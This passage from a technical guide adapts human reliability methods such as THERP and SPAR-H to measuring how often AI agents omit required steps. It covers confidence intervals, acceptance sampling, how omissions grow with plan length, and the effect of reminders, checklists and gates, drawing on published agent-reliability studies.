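| IDHEAS (2021) | Base probabilities for failures in detection, understanding, decisions, action and teamwork | Applies weights for other factors and adds the chance of running out of time | A collection of operating, simulator and experimental data, with some expert judgement |

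THERP comes closest to giving an omission rate, because it has values for single written steps. SPAR-H saves time by not requiring the analyst to divide a task into steps, but it gives a probability for the whole task, so it cannot show which step is likely to be omitted.

### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism is that the data is sparse. An NRC evaluation of expert judgement found that experts' estimates of error probabilities were consistent, but it had no actual error frequencies to compare them with, so the experts could all have been wrong in the same way. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra write in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* that many older methods lacked strong data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions. In response, they collected human-error data from nuclear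 plants, other industries and experiments, and sorted it into 27 tables. This is an improvement, though data from one setting still has to be generalised to another.

Analysts also disagree with each other. In the reviewer example, an analyst who picks a "low" dependence level expects about 5 omissions to remain, while one who picks "high" expects about 20. The choice of method is another source of disagreement, since there are about fifty worldwide. In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for a single method, or guidance on when to use each one. One result was the NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, published in 2021, which aims, among other things, to reduce the variation between analysts.

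The third criticism concerns multiplying factors together. Under SPAR-H, barely adequate time multiplies the probability of a wrong diagnosis by 10, high stress by 2 and an incomplete procedure by 20. Starting from 0.01, the three together give 0.01 × 400 = 4, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors make things worse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, where N is the nominal probability and C the product of the multipliers:

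P = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

This gives 4 / 4.99 ≈ 0.80. The correction keeps the answer below 1, but it doesn't establish that stress and poor procedures combine in this way. IDHEAS-G lists the combined effect of several factors and the validation of its own calculations as subjects that need more research.

Defenders of the older methods can reply that these methods promised less than critics assume. Swain and Guttmann said their probabilities should be good enough to compare equipment and procedures within a plant, and to make rough comparisons between plants. If every value in a table were three times too high, the ranking of two designs would usually be the same, so the tables are reasonable for choosing between designs. That doesn't help with deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to use, because that decision depends on the actual rate.

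### Measure the agent's own rate

Bell and Swain tell analysts to use better data than the Handbook's whenever they can find it. O'Reilly's *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)*, a textbook chapter, lists testing among the options when the Handbook has no suitable value. For an agent, testing should come first. The analyst runs the agent repeatedly on the real task, with the harness and model version that people will use, and resets the environment between runs.

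Counting opportunities is easier too. An NRC project that calculated human error rates from plants' event reports needed a separate worksheet to work out the opportunities for error. For an agent, the step table and the traces provide the counts of both omissions and opportunities.

With a budget of 100 runs, the analyst can test 100 different releases once each, or ten releases ten times each. Testing more releases gives a better estimate of the overall omission rate, because ten releases may happen to be unusually easy or hard, and repeating them doesn't correct for that. But the analyst needs some repetition to tell whether an agent omits a step by chance or whenever it handles a certain kind of release. Testing each release two or three times is a reasonable compromise.

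*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, divides reliability into four parts: consistency across runs, robustness, predictability and safety. It proposes twelve metrics to measure them. Across 14 models and two benchmarks, gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

Consistency between runs is useful alongside the omission rate but can't replace it. If an agent omits a step with probability p, two independent runs will both omit it or both do it with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 96% for a step omitted in 2% of runs and 50% for a step omitted in half of them. It is 100% for a step the agent never does, so an agent that always leaves out the backup is perfectly consistent on that step.

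### Estimate what makes omissions more likely

An agent's performance shaping factors are conditions that a developer can set directly, which allows a proper experiment.

| Factor | How to vary it |
|---|---|
| Context load | Add or remove earlier messages and documents before the step is due |
| Tool count | Offer only the tools needed for the release, or many others as well |
| Interruptions | Insert an unrelated request partway through |
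| Reasoning effort | Change the model's setting |
| Model version | Run the same releases on each version |

The analyst should assign these conditions at random and test each release under several of them. Otherwise, differences between releases could be mistaken for effects of the conditions. For example, large releases tend to fill more of the context and have more steps, so a simple comparison could lead the analyst to attribute omissions to context when the length of the plan caused them.

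A logistic regression can then separate the effects. It models the odds of an omission, which are the probability p divided by 1 − p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = step + task + run + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a factor, such as the number of interruptions, and each b is the size of its effect. The step term accounts for some steps being easier to forget than others. The task term accounts for unusually difficult releases, and the run term accounts for runs in which the agent loses track and omits several steps. Treating these three terms as random effects also pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which is sensible when a step has had only one or two omissions.

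Suppose the estimate of b for one interruption is 0.69. Since e^0.69 ≈ 2, an interruption doubles the odds of omission. This raises a 2% chance of omission to about 3.9%, and a 10% chance to about 18%. The probability stays below 1 no matter how many factors the analyst adds.

SPAR-H's correction does the same thing, since multiplying the odds N / (1 − N) by C and converting back to a probability gives the formula above. But the regression estimates the multipliers from the agent's own runs, and can test whether they combine as assumed. For example, if interruptions do more harm when the context is nearly full, an interaction term for the two will show it.

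The main limit is the number of omissions. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events for each effect in a logistic regression, so 36 omissions would support at most three effects, too few for the five factors above. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an interruption raises the omission rate from 2% to 4%, an analyst needs about 1,140 independent opportunities with the interruption and the same number without. With the clustering in the release example, that means roughly 155 runs of each kind.

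### The interval for 36 omissions

The agent omitted 36 of 1,800 required steps, so its omission rate is 2.0%. If the steps were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.4% to 2.8%. This interval uses Wilson's formula, which is more accurate than the usual "plus or minus" calculation when a rate is close to zero.

But the steps are not independent. If they were, a release with 16 required steps would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28% chance of at least one omission, and a release with 20 would have a 33% chance. With 50 releases of each kind, about 30 of the 100 runs would contain an omission. Only 19 do, and even a count below 25 would be very unlikely if the 36 omissions were scattered at random.

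Suppose 12 runs have one omission each, two runs have two each, and five runs have four each, for a total of 36. In each of the five runs with four omissions, the agent failed to notice that the database had changed, so it omitted all four database steps. If each missed trigger counts as one error, the agent made 21 errors rather than 36. The estimate is therefore based on less evidence than 1,800 independent opportunities would provide.

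To allow for this, the analyst calculates the interval from whole runs. At the average rate of 2%, a run with 16 steps should have 0.32 omissions and one with 20 steps should have 0.40. The analyst subtracts the expected number from the actual number in each run, squares the differences and adds them up. If the 16 omissions outside the five bad runs are divided evenly between the two kinds of release, the total is 85.6, and those five runs account for three-quarters of it. The standard error is:

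√(85.6 × 100/99) / 1,800 ≈ 0.0052

The 95% interval is then 2.0% ± 1.96 × 0.52%, or about 1.0% to 3.0%. It is as wide as an interval from about 735 independent opportunities. Resampling the runs gives a similar interval. Each resample draws 100 runs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. After several thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval.

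If some runs repeat the same release, the analyst should resample releases instead of runs, because runs of the same release probably share its difficulties.

The share of affected runs, 19%, needs its own interval, which is about 13% to 28%. This share may be the more useful number for someone who has to rely on each release.

Both figures also depend on the mix of work. In this example, the agent omitted 28 of 1,000 steps (2.8%) in releases that changed the database and 8 of 800 (1.0%) in the others. If only one future release in ten changes the database, the expected omission rate falls to about 1.2%, even though the agent is no better. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers calculate the rate for their own mix.

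### When there are no omissions

An agent's omission rate may be above zero even if no omissions are observed. If the agent omits nothing in n independent opportunities, the 95% upper confidence limit on its omission rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate p, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If there were no omissions in 1,800 opportunities, the limit would be 3/1,800 ≈ 0.17%. This again assumes independence, and data without omissions can't show how much they would cluster. It is safer to report a limit for runs. If 100 runs had no omissions, the share of runs with an omission could still be as high as 3%. The omission rate could be that high too if a run could omit every step.

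The bound is weakest for conditional steps. Only 50 of the releases required the database backup, so even if the agent never missed it, the true omission rate could be as high as about 6%. An average over all 20 steps hides this, although the backup is one of the most important steps. The analyst can tighten the bound by including more releases with database changes in the test, as long as they then reweight the overall omission rate to match the normal mix of releases.

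### Weight omissions by their consequences

An omission rate gives a missing message to the support team the same weight as a missing backup. In Bell and Swain's control-room example, the engineers who modelled the plant decided which of the 27 possible errors mattered. They counted nine as contributing to system failure, dismissed 16, and set two aside for a separate analysis.

A finer method is to weight each omission by the staff time it is expected to waste. Suppose a missing support message wastes one hour. A database update without a backup has a 2% chance of losing data that would take 1,000 hours to restore, so it wastes 20 hours on average. In 100 releases, one agent forgets ten messages and another makes two updates without a backup. The first agent has five times as many omissions, but they waste 10 hours in total, compared with an expected 40 hours for the second.

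The harm from omitting separate steps can't always be added up. In the five releases where the agent missed the database change, it omitted both the backup and the update. No data was at risk because nothing had been updated, but the new code failed on the old structure. If the agent had omitted only the backup, the new code would have worked but the data would have been at risk. An event tree handles this well because the analyst assigns the harm to a whole path through the tree instead of to each step.

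Some omissions do harm until someone notices them. Suppose an agent turns off an alarm during a weekly release and forgets to turn it on again 2% of the time. Bell and Swain estimate how long such a fault lasts from the time between checks and the chance that each check misses it. With no checks, the alarm stays off for the whole week after each omission, so on average it is off 2% of the time. With a daily check that misses the fault 10% of the time, the alarm stays off for an average of 24 + 2.4 + 0.24 + … ≈ 27 hours of the 168 in a week after each omission. It is then off for 0.02 × 27/168 ≈ 0.3% of the time, although the omission rate hasn't changed.

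The analyst should choose the severity weights before seeing the results and also report the unweighted rate. A weighted rate can depend almost entirely on one or two rare events, which makes it much less certain than the unweighted rate.

### How many runs before accepting an agent

An organisation deciding whether to use an agent first has to set a limit, such as an omission in no more than 1% of runs. Acceptance sampling, which factories use to test batches of goods, then gives the number of runs the agent must complete. The table shows this number for 95% confidence that the true share of runs with an omission is below the limit.

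| Limit on runs with an omission | No affected run allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |

The plan that allows no omissions needs the fewest runs, but it rejects many good agents. An agent that omits something in 0.2% of runs, a fifth of the 1% limit, has only a 0.998²⁹⁹ ≈ 55% chance of completing 299 runs without an omission. With 628 runs and two affected runs allowed, its chance of passing is about 87%. The extra runs are often worthwhile, since rejecting a good agent means more development and another test.

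The release agent would almost certainly fail to meet even the 5% limit. It omits steps in 19% of its runs, so we would expect omissions in about 11 of 59 runs.

An organisation may want a separate limit for its most important steps. Showing that the agent omits the backup less than 1% of the time takes 299 database changes without a missed backup, or about 600 releases if only half of them change the database. Simulating releases that always include a database change is then likely to take less work, provided that the agent behaves the same way in simulation.

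A team has to fix the number of runs in advance. If it keeps testing until the results look good, or tries several small changes and submits whichever passes, it will eventually get a poor agent accepted by luck. The result also applies only to the model version, harness and kind of work tested. If an imperfect detector produced the counts, the team has to correct them before using them.

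## Measure how omissions grow with the length of the plan

Suppose an organisation has measured an agent's omission rate on 20-step releases and now wants to give it an 80-step job. The longer plan has more steps to omit, so more runs will contain at least one omission even if the agent is just as reliable at each step. The agent may also become less reliable as the plan grows, and a test on short plans can easily fail to show this.

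### Constant and rising rates

In the simplest model, the agent omits each step with the same probability p, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. It completes all n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one omission is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, this is about 10% for 10 steps, 18% for 20, 33% for 40 and 55% for 80.

Under the same formula, half of all runs contain an omission when the plan is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) steps long. This is 69 steps at an omission rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

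Now suppose that the rate rises by 0.02 percentage points with each step, from 0.92% at the first step to 2.5% at step 80. The table compares the share of runs with at least one omission under the two models.

| Steps in the plan | Constant rate of 1% | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 41.0% |
| 80 | 55.2% | 74.9% |

At 10 steps, the two models predict practically the same results. Comparing early and late steps within such a short plan hardly helps to distinguish them, because the rising rate averages 0.96% over the first five steps and 1.06% over the last five. An analyst would need about 31,000 runs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In an 80-step plan, the rising rate averages 1.31% over the first half and 2.11% over the second, and about 100 runs are enough for the same chance of detection.

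These figures assume that omissions are independent, but in the release example they clustered. Comparing omission rates at different positions and plan lengths is therefore safer than relying on the share of affected runs.

The omission rate could also depend on the length of the whole plan, so that an agent is less reliable from the first step of a long plan. Swain and Guttmann's table for written procedures, for example, gives roughly three times the omission probability for lists of more than ten steps as for shorter lists.

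### Four meanings of length

Studies of long tasks measure length in at least four ways, and each can grow without the others.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can grow on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Actions that the task requires | The release needs more checks |
| Tokens in context | Pieces of text that the model has to process | The test program prints a very long log |
| Turns | Exchanges between the model and its tools or user | The agent closes four valves with four commands instead of one script |
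| Human time | How long a person would need | One step requires an hour of careful reading |

An omission rate should be based on the number of steps a task requires, not the number of actions the agent takes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's length as the fewest actions that would complete it. In the paper's example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. The task's length is still eight if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one of them.

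Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models. Planning errors and forgetting came to dominate the failures as tasks grew, but their larger share doesn't necessarily mean that these errors became more frequent per step.

Tokens and turns usually increase together, but Gamage separated their effects statistically. Across 4,004 trials, rule violations rose with the number of tokens (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸), while the number of turns had no detectable effect (p = 0.78). Most of these violations were broken prohibitions, which are errors of commission, but the result is still a good reason to vary tokens and turns separately when studying omissions.

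There is also no fixed rate for converting turns into steps. When Sinha and colleagues divided the same number of steps into turns of different sizes, Qwen3 32B did poorly with many simple turns. Gemma3 12B did best with very small or very large turns and badly with medium-sized ones.

### Omissions as instructions multiply

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) counts omissions separately from other errors. Its benchmark, IFScale, asks a model to write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. A missing word is an omission, and a variant such as "accountable" for "accountability" is a modification. When the list had 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Omissions became much more common than modifications as the list grew, with a ratio as high as 35 to one for Llama 4 Scout.

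If the omission rate were constant, a model would include about the same share of the words however long the list was. Instead, the share fell, in three different ways:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then declined.
- GPT-4.1 declined steadily.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped quickly and levelled off at a low share.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues call the last pattern "exponential decay", but the constant-rate model doesn't predict it. Under that model, the share of *complete reports* falls exponentially, while the share of *words included* stays constant.

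Models also made more errors on words near the end of the list, especially when it had 150–200 words. Beyond about 300 words this bias mostly disappeared, because the models were failing throughout the list.

Newer models omit far fewer words. The software company Arize repeated the test in 2026, in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models gave much the same results as before, but new ones included all 500 words, so the original test would have put their omission rate at zero. On longer lists, DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750 and omitted nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 omitted about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. The exact limits are rough because Arize made few calls to some models (92 to GPT-5.5). Arize also has a commercial interest, since it sells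 tools for monitoring agents.

The very long lists also caused other kinds of failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes started a report and then stopped with a note that the request was impractical. Words missing from these unfinished reports are omissions, but they are missing because the model stopped early, so mixing these reports with finished ones will produce a misleading curve.

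IFScale also differs from an agent's work in that the required words compete for space in one report, whereas the steps of a software release don't. With 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that other groups have repeatedly replicated this decline. However, some of the most striking figures are weaker evidence than they seem. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which five models given 80 rules produced almost no answers free of violations. A constant violation rate of 5.6% per rule would leave only 1% of answers perfect (0.944⁸⁰ ≈ 0.01), so this result alone doesn't show that the rate rises with the number of rules.

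### Errors by position

*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) tested whether models could read a description of a maze with locked doors and list every move needed to get through it, including detours to collect keys. The success rate fell roughly as e^(−L/L₀), where L is the number of moves in the correct route and L₀ is a constant for each model. L₀ ranged from 1.6 for Llama 3.2 3B to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A constant 1.2% chance of a fatal error at each move would produce the Gemini curve.

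The errors were largely omissions. Ramezanali and colleagues measured precision, the share of the model's moves that were correct, and recall, the share of the required moves that it included. For Llama 4 Maverick, precision stayed high on longer routes while recall fell sharply.

A constant error rate per step fits the success rates well, but not the positions of the first errors. An error at step 5, for example, was much more likely on an 80-move route than on a 20-move route, whereas a constant rate would make the two equally likely. The success rates can still follow an exponential curve because they depend only on the total risk along the route.

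This suggests that the length of the whole task affects even the early steps. However, long routes may also have harder beginnings, such as a detour to find a key. The models wrote each route in one answer without tools, so they had no chance to notice a locked door and go back.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3 32B, the best of the group in this test, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the error rate was not constant.

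To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history. Even when the history was all correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that a longer context reduces accuracy. Adding wrong answers to the history reduced accuracy further, an effect they call self-conditioning. The largest models were almost unaffected by length up to turn 100, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, so it may matter less for today's reasoning models.

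The study also shows that a short test can miss a decline in accuracy. Some models that performed perfectly at a task length of 100 became steadily less accurate as the task got longer.

In a 400-step bookkeeping task, the rate depended on the kind of error. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3 8B, a small model, process one record per step while keeping a count and marking any record it had seen before. Over 20 runs, it made these errors:

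- The count was correct in all 8,000 steps.
- Errors in processing the current record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step.
- Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

An average over all three would have hidden these differences. The extra missed duplicates in the second half were those whose earlier copy was 150 or 300 steps back, distances that could only occur late in the task. When the earlier copy was 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so position alone does not explain the rise in duplicate errors. The model also wrongly marked 39 new records as duplicates in the second half, compared with one in the first. These false alarms are errors of commission, whereas a missed duplicate resembles an omitted check.

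Serval then added irrelevant text before each step. The number of steps and turns stayed the same, but the count was now wrong in all 20 runs. This supports treating context load as a separate cause of error.

Neither Serval nor Sinha and colleagues measured how often an agent forgets a step in a plan, because their models received each step when it was due. Coding agents provide more direct evidence. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) examined whether each function an agent wrote followed an instruction in the agent's configuration file. In 756 of 1,150 runs (65.7%), at least one function did not, and the first failure typically came at the fourth function. After the first failure, only 55.0% of functions complied.

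The low figure might mean that one omission leads to others, but it could also be a selection effect. Runs with a high omission rate from the start are more likely to have a first omission, so they make up more of the sample afterwards. Compliance fell within sessions, but the study found no effect of session length after controlling for the task. Comparisons by difficulty have a similar problem, because hard cases can differ in more than length. Vasudevan and colleagues found that the share of outcome-complete runs that broke a rule rose from 11% in light cases to 45% in hard ones.

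### Time horizons and omissions

METR finds an agent's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rates on tasks that take people different lengths of time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person fits METR's data about as well. An agent would then have a half-life, so if it succeeded at half of one-hour tasks, it would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

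This model predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50% (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data.

In February 2026, however, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls during a task. A more flexible curve gave a declining rate for every model. Ord also warned that estimates of the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time were very uncertain, because two curves that fitted the data about equally well gave estimates that differed by a factor of 20.

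The average failure rate can fall even if no task gets safer as the agent works. Suppose half the tasks have a 0.5% chance of failure per minute and the other half 3.5%, so the average at the start is 2%. After 40 minutes, 82% of the runs on easy tasks are still going, compared with 24% on hard ones. The average chance of failing in the next minute is now only about 1.2%, because most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks. Ord noted this problem in 2025, in a footnote to the half-life paper.

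Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve with a declining failure rate is compatible with a constant, falling or rising rate within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help distinguish these cases. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. If two successes at the shorter task are more common than one at the longer, the risk grows faster than human time.

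Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling rate in either. In the older release, all five leading models showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer one, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times, and no leading model showed a clear rise on the tasks that METR timed with people. Even a clear rise could mean that agents get worse as they work, or that long tasks are harder for them than the human times suggest.

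Time horizons are even less informative about omissions, because a run can skip steps and still succeed. At most, a success rate limits how often the agent makes fatal omissions. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts at a 200-step task, and omitting any step would make it fail. If omissions are independent, its omission rate is at most about 0.35% per step (1 − 0.5^(1/200)). If the task can succeed without some steps, the agent could omit those at any rate.

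### An experiment on plan length

Evidence from several artificial tasks is against a constant rate, but none of these studies varies the length of a tool-using agent's plan while keeping the steps equally difficult. The following experiment would do that.

The agent receives a plan of 10, 20, 40 or 80 steps at the start. For each step, it must find one fact about a server and enter it in a register. The register's log provides a receipt. The steps don't depend on each other, so one omission doesn't make later steps impossible. The register accepts only one entry at a time, because an agent that could write a single script for all 80 entries would have far fewer opportunities to omit one.

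Kutomanov's experiment with GPT-4o mini also used uniform units. Each instruction was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checked every replacement. For the server task, the analyst should also try each step on its own to check that all are about equally easy, then put the steps in random order.

Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths. Each longer plan should therefore begin with all the steps of the next shorter one, so the first 40 steps of the 80-step plan are the 40-step plan. The first ten steps then appear in the same positions in all four plans, and any difference in how often the agent omits them must come from the length of the plan or from chance.

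The test should also separate the effect of a step's position in the plan from that of context length. If each step adds 500 tokens, the agent reaches step 71 with 35,000 tokens of earlier work in its context. In half the runs of each length, the harness should add 35,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the first step, so that step 1 in these runs has about the same context length as step 71 in the others. A smaller test can vary the number of turns by allowing one or several tool calls per turn.

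A third comparison tests whether one omission leads to another. In some of the 80-step runs, the harness deletes step 20 from the history and removes its entry from the register, so that the agent seems to have skipped it. The analyst then compares omissions in the next 20 steps with those in unedited runs.

For each step, the analyst records separately whether the agent did it, did it correctly and did it in order. Serval's first scoring method gave each line only one error label, so one kind of error could hide another, and Serval had to rescore all the results. Two kinds of omission also need their own counts:

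- **The closing step.** Post-completion errors could raise its omission rate, so it should stay out of the comparison between early and late steps.
- **Steps lost to early stopping.** An agent that stops at step 60 omits the last 20 steps, which would look like a rate that rises with position.

The logistic regression used for other performance shaping factors can estimate the effects of position, plan length, context load and earlier omissions. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar model to estimate when an agent will first take an action that ends the episode. When measuring omissions, however, the analyst should keep scoring each run after its first omission. Otherwise, only the more reliable runs would remain at late positions, and the omission rate would seem to fall.

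The table shows what each model predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Model | Late steps compared with early steps in the 80-step plan | First ten steps in the 80-step plan compared with the 10-step plan | Effect of irrelevant text | Effect of a planted omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Same | Same | None | None |
| Rate rises with position | More omissions | Same | None | None |
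| Rate rises with plan length | Same | More omissions | None | None |
| Rate rises with context load | More omissions | Nearly the same | More omissions | None |
| Rate rises after an omission | More omissions | Same | None | More omissions |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. If late steps have more omissions and adding irrelevant text has the same effect on early steps, context load is probably the main cause. If irrelevant text has no effect and late steps are still worse, position or earlier omissions are better explanations. The planted omissions help to decide between those two.

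Comparing the first ten steps requires the most short runs. If the longer plan doubles the omission rate on these steps from 1% to 2%, the analyst needs about 230 runs of each plan for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and more if omissions cluster.

Failing to find a difference is not enough to support the constant-rate model. In Serval's experiment, the error rate for processing records was 1.3 times as high after step 200 as before it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.82 to 2.3, so the true rate could have stayed flat or doubled. The analyst should decide beforehand how small a difference must be to count as constant. One reasonable rule requires the whole 95% interval for the ratio of late to early omissions to lie between two-thirds and 1.5. If the true rate is a constant 1%, about 320 runs of the 80-step plan give an 80% chance of meeting this rule.

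If a strong agent omits almost nothing in 80 steps, the analyst should extend the plan to several hundred, since the newest models in Arize's test showed no decline until the list was longer than 500 words.

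## Reduce omissions through checklists, enforced steps and review

Measures against omissions range from a reminder, which the agent can ignore, to a gate that blocks further actions until the agent completes a required step. Intermediate measures are displaying a checklist, giving an instruction at each turn, and presenting the procedure one step at a time. Stronger measures tend to work better, but they also do more damage when their software misidentifies which step is due.

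### What makes a good reminder

Prospective memory is the ability to remember to do something at the right moment later. In 1991, a controller at Los Angeles airport told a commuter aircraft to wait on the runway, forgot about it, and cleared another aircraft to land there. The collision killed 34 people. Dismukes and Nowinski write in *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error* that the controller could almost certainly have described the plan for the waiting aircraft if asked, but it didn't come to mind when it was needed.

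For *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes read 1,299 airline incident reports and found 75 that described a memory failure by a pilot. All but one of these were failures of prospective memory. Reporting is voluntary, so the numbers don't show how common such failures are. In the largest group, 27 of the 74, the pilots lacked an adequate cue. For example, thirteen crews landed without clearance. In 12 of these cases, the approach controller had told the crew to contact the tower later instead of immediately, so the usual prompt came before it was time to act.

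Nowinski and colleagues argue that a good cue calls one specific action to mind and is hard to miss when that action is due. A cockpit warning that announces "Gear, Gear" does both. One pilot started a clock as a reminder to turn off two fuel pumps, but nothing about the clock drew attention at the right moment, and the tank emptied. *What influences the selection of contextual cues when starting a new routine* summarises research that also favours cues that appear at the right time over cues that are always visible, as well as plans that name both the cue and the task.

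An experiment by Dodhia and Dismukes, described by Dismukes and Nowinski, shows how much timing matters. People answering blocks of test questions were sometimes interrupted by another block and had to remember to return to the unfinished one afterwards.

| What people saw | Interrupted blocks resumed |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 48% |
| A four-second reminder when the interruption began | 65% |
| A four-second blank screen when the interruption began | 65% |
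| The message "End of interruption" when it ended | 90% |
| A pause of 8–12 seconds when it ended | 88% |

The early reminder worked no better than a blank screen, while a short message at the end prevented most of the omissions. An agent's instructions at the start of a run resemble the early reminder, but the harness can add a late one. In the software release, as soon as the live check passes, the harness could remind the agent to notify the support team. The effect may differ in size for agents, because the experiment tested people.

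Reminders are most useful for steps that are easy to forget. James Reason suggests looking at the features of a step instead of the mental process behind an omission, because even the person who made the error often can't explain it. *It's Not Just About Bricks and Mortar*, by Love, Davis and colleagues, lists several features from this research that make people more likely to omit a step: the previous step doesn't prompt it, it is the second of two similar steps, or it involves something hidden from view.

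Reminders can also make people less careful. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people made omission errors in 49.1% of scenarios without computer alerts, 8.3% of those with correct alerts, and 77.8% of those where the system failed to give a needed alert. A reminder system that covers only some steps could therefore make omissions of the other steps more common.

### Checklists and clearer procedures

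A checklist puts the reminders for a procedure in one place. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* recommends checklists for slips and omissions, which it distinguishes from mistakes. According to *Safety in Healthcare*, airlines keep their checklists short by listing only the items at each stage of a flight that could be dangerous to forget. Swain and Guttmann estimate that people who correctly tick off each step omit steps about a third as often as people who don't.

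An agent also needs to know exactly what each item requires. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested this with SOP-Bench, a benchmark based on standard operating procedures from industries such as healthcare, finance and logistics. DeepSeek V3.2 gave the correct answer in 61% of tasks with the original procedures in its prompt, and in 83% with rewritten ones.

The rewrite marked requirements with words such as "MUST" and "MAY", but in early trials these keywords alone made almost no difference. The version that worked also named the exact tool for each step, gave decision thresholds and covered unusual cases. A clearer procedure can make the answer easier to guess without completing the steps, and part of the gain came from such shortcuts. The share of correct answers that the model reached with fewer than half the expected tools rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

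### A checklist, directives and a gate compared

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han) compares several measures on the same tasks. A simulated user gives the agent a plan for buying goods and services, then asks for the plan's steps out of order over 44 turns. Midway, the user cancels one step and changes what some others depend on. The user also mentions finished steps without asking the agent to repeat them. The agent carries out a step by writing the step's code and a new work-order number, and a program checks for an exact match.

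All the agents receive the plan and the conversation. The comparison adds one of three measures:

- **Checklist.** Each turn includes an accurate list of which steps are done, blocked or cancelled.
- **Directive.** Software outside the prompt works out which step the user means and tells the agent what to do, for example to execute it now or to leave it because it is already done.
- **Gate.** The agent gets the same directives, and the software also refuses any entry for a step that is finished, blocked or cancelled.

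An episode counts as a strict success only if the agent does every eligible step exactly once when the user asks, repeats a step only on request, and does nothing else. The table gives the share of strict successes for ten-step plans, with 128 episodes in each cell.

| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B without reasoning | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
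| Conversation only | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directives | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Directives and gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

When the agents did not reason before each reply, every stronger measure improved their results. Reasoning narrowed the gaps so much that no row in the middle column differs significantly from the one above it. The two Qwen3-235B results for the gate may also overstate its benefit, because the scoring counts a code as an entry even when the agent quotes it while declining to act. When Zhang and colleagues stopped penalizing these quotes, the gate was no longer significantly better than directives for this model.

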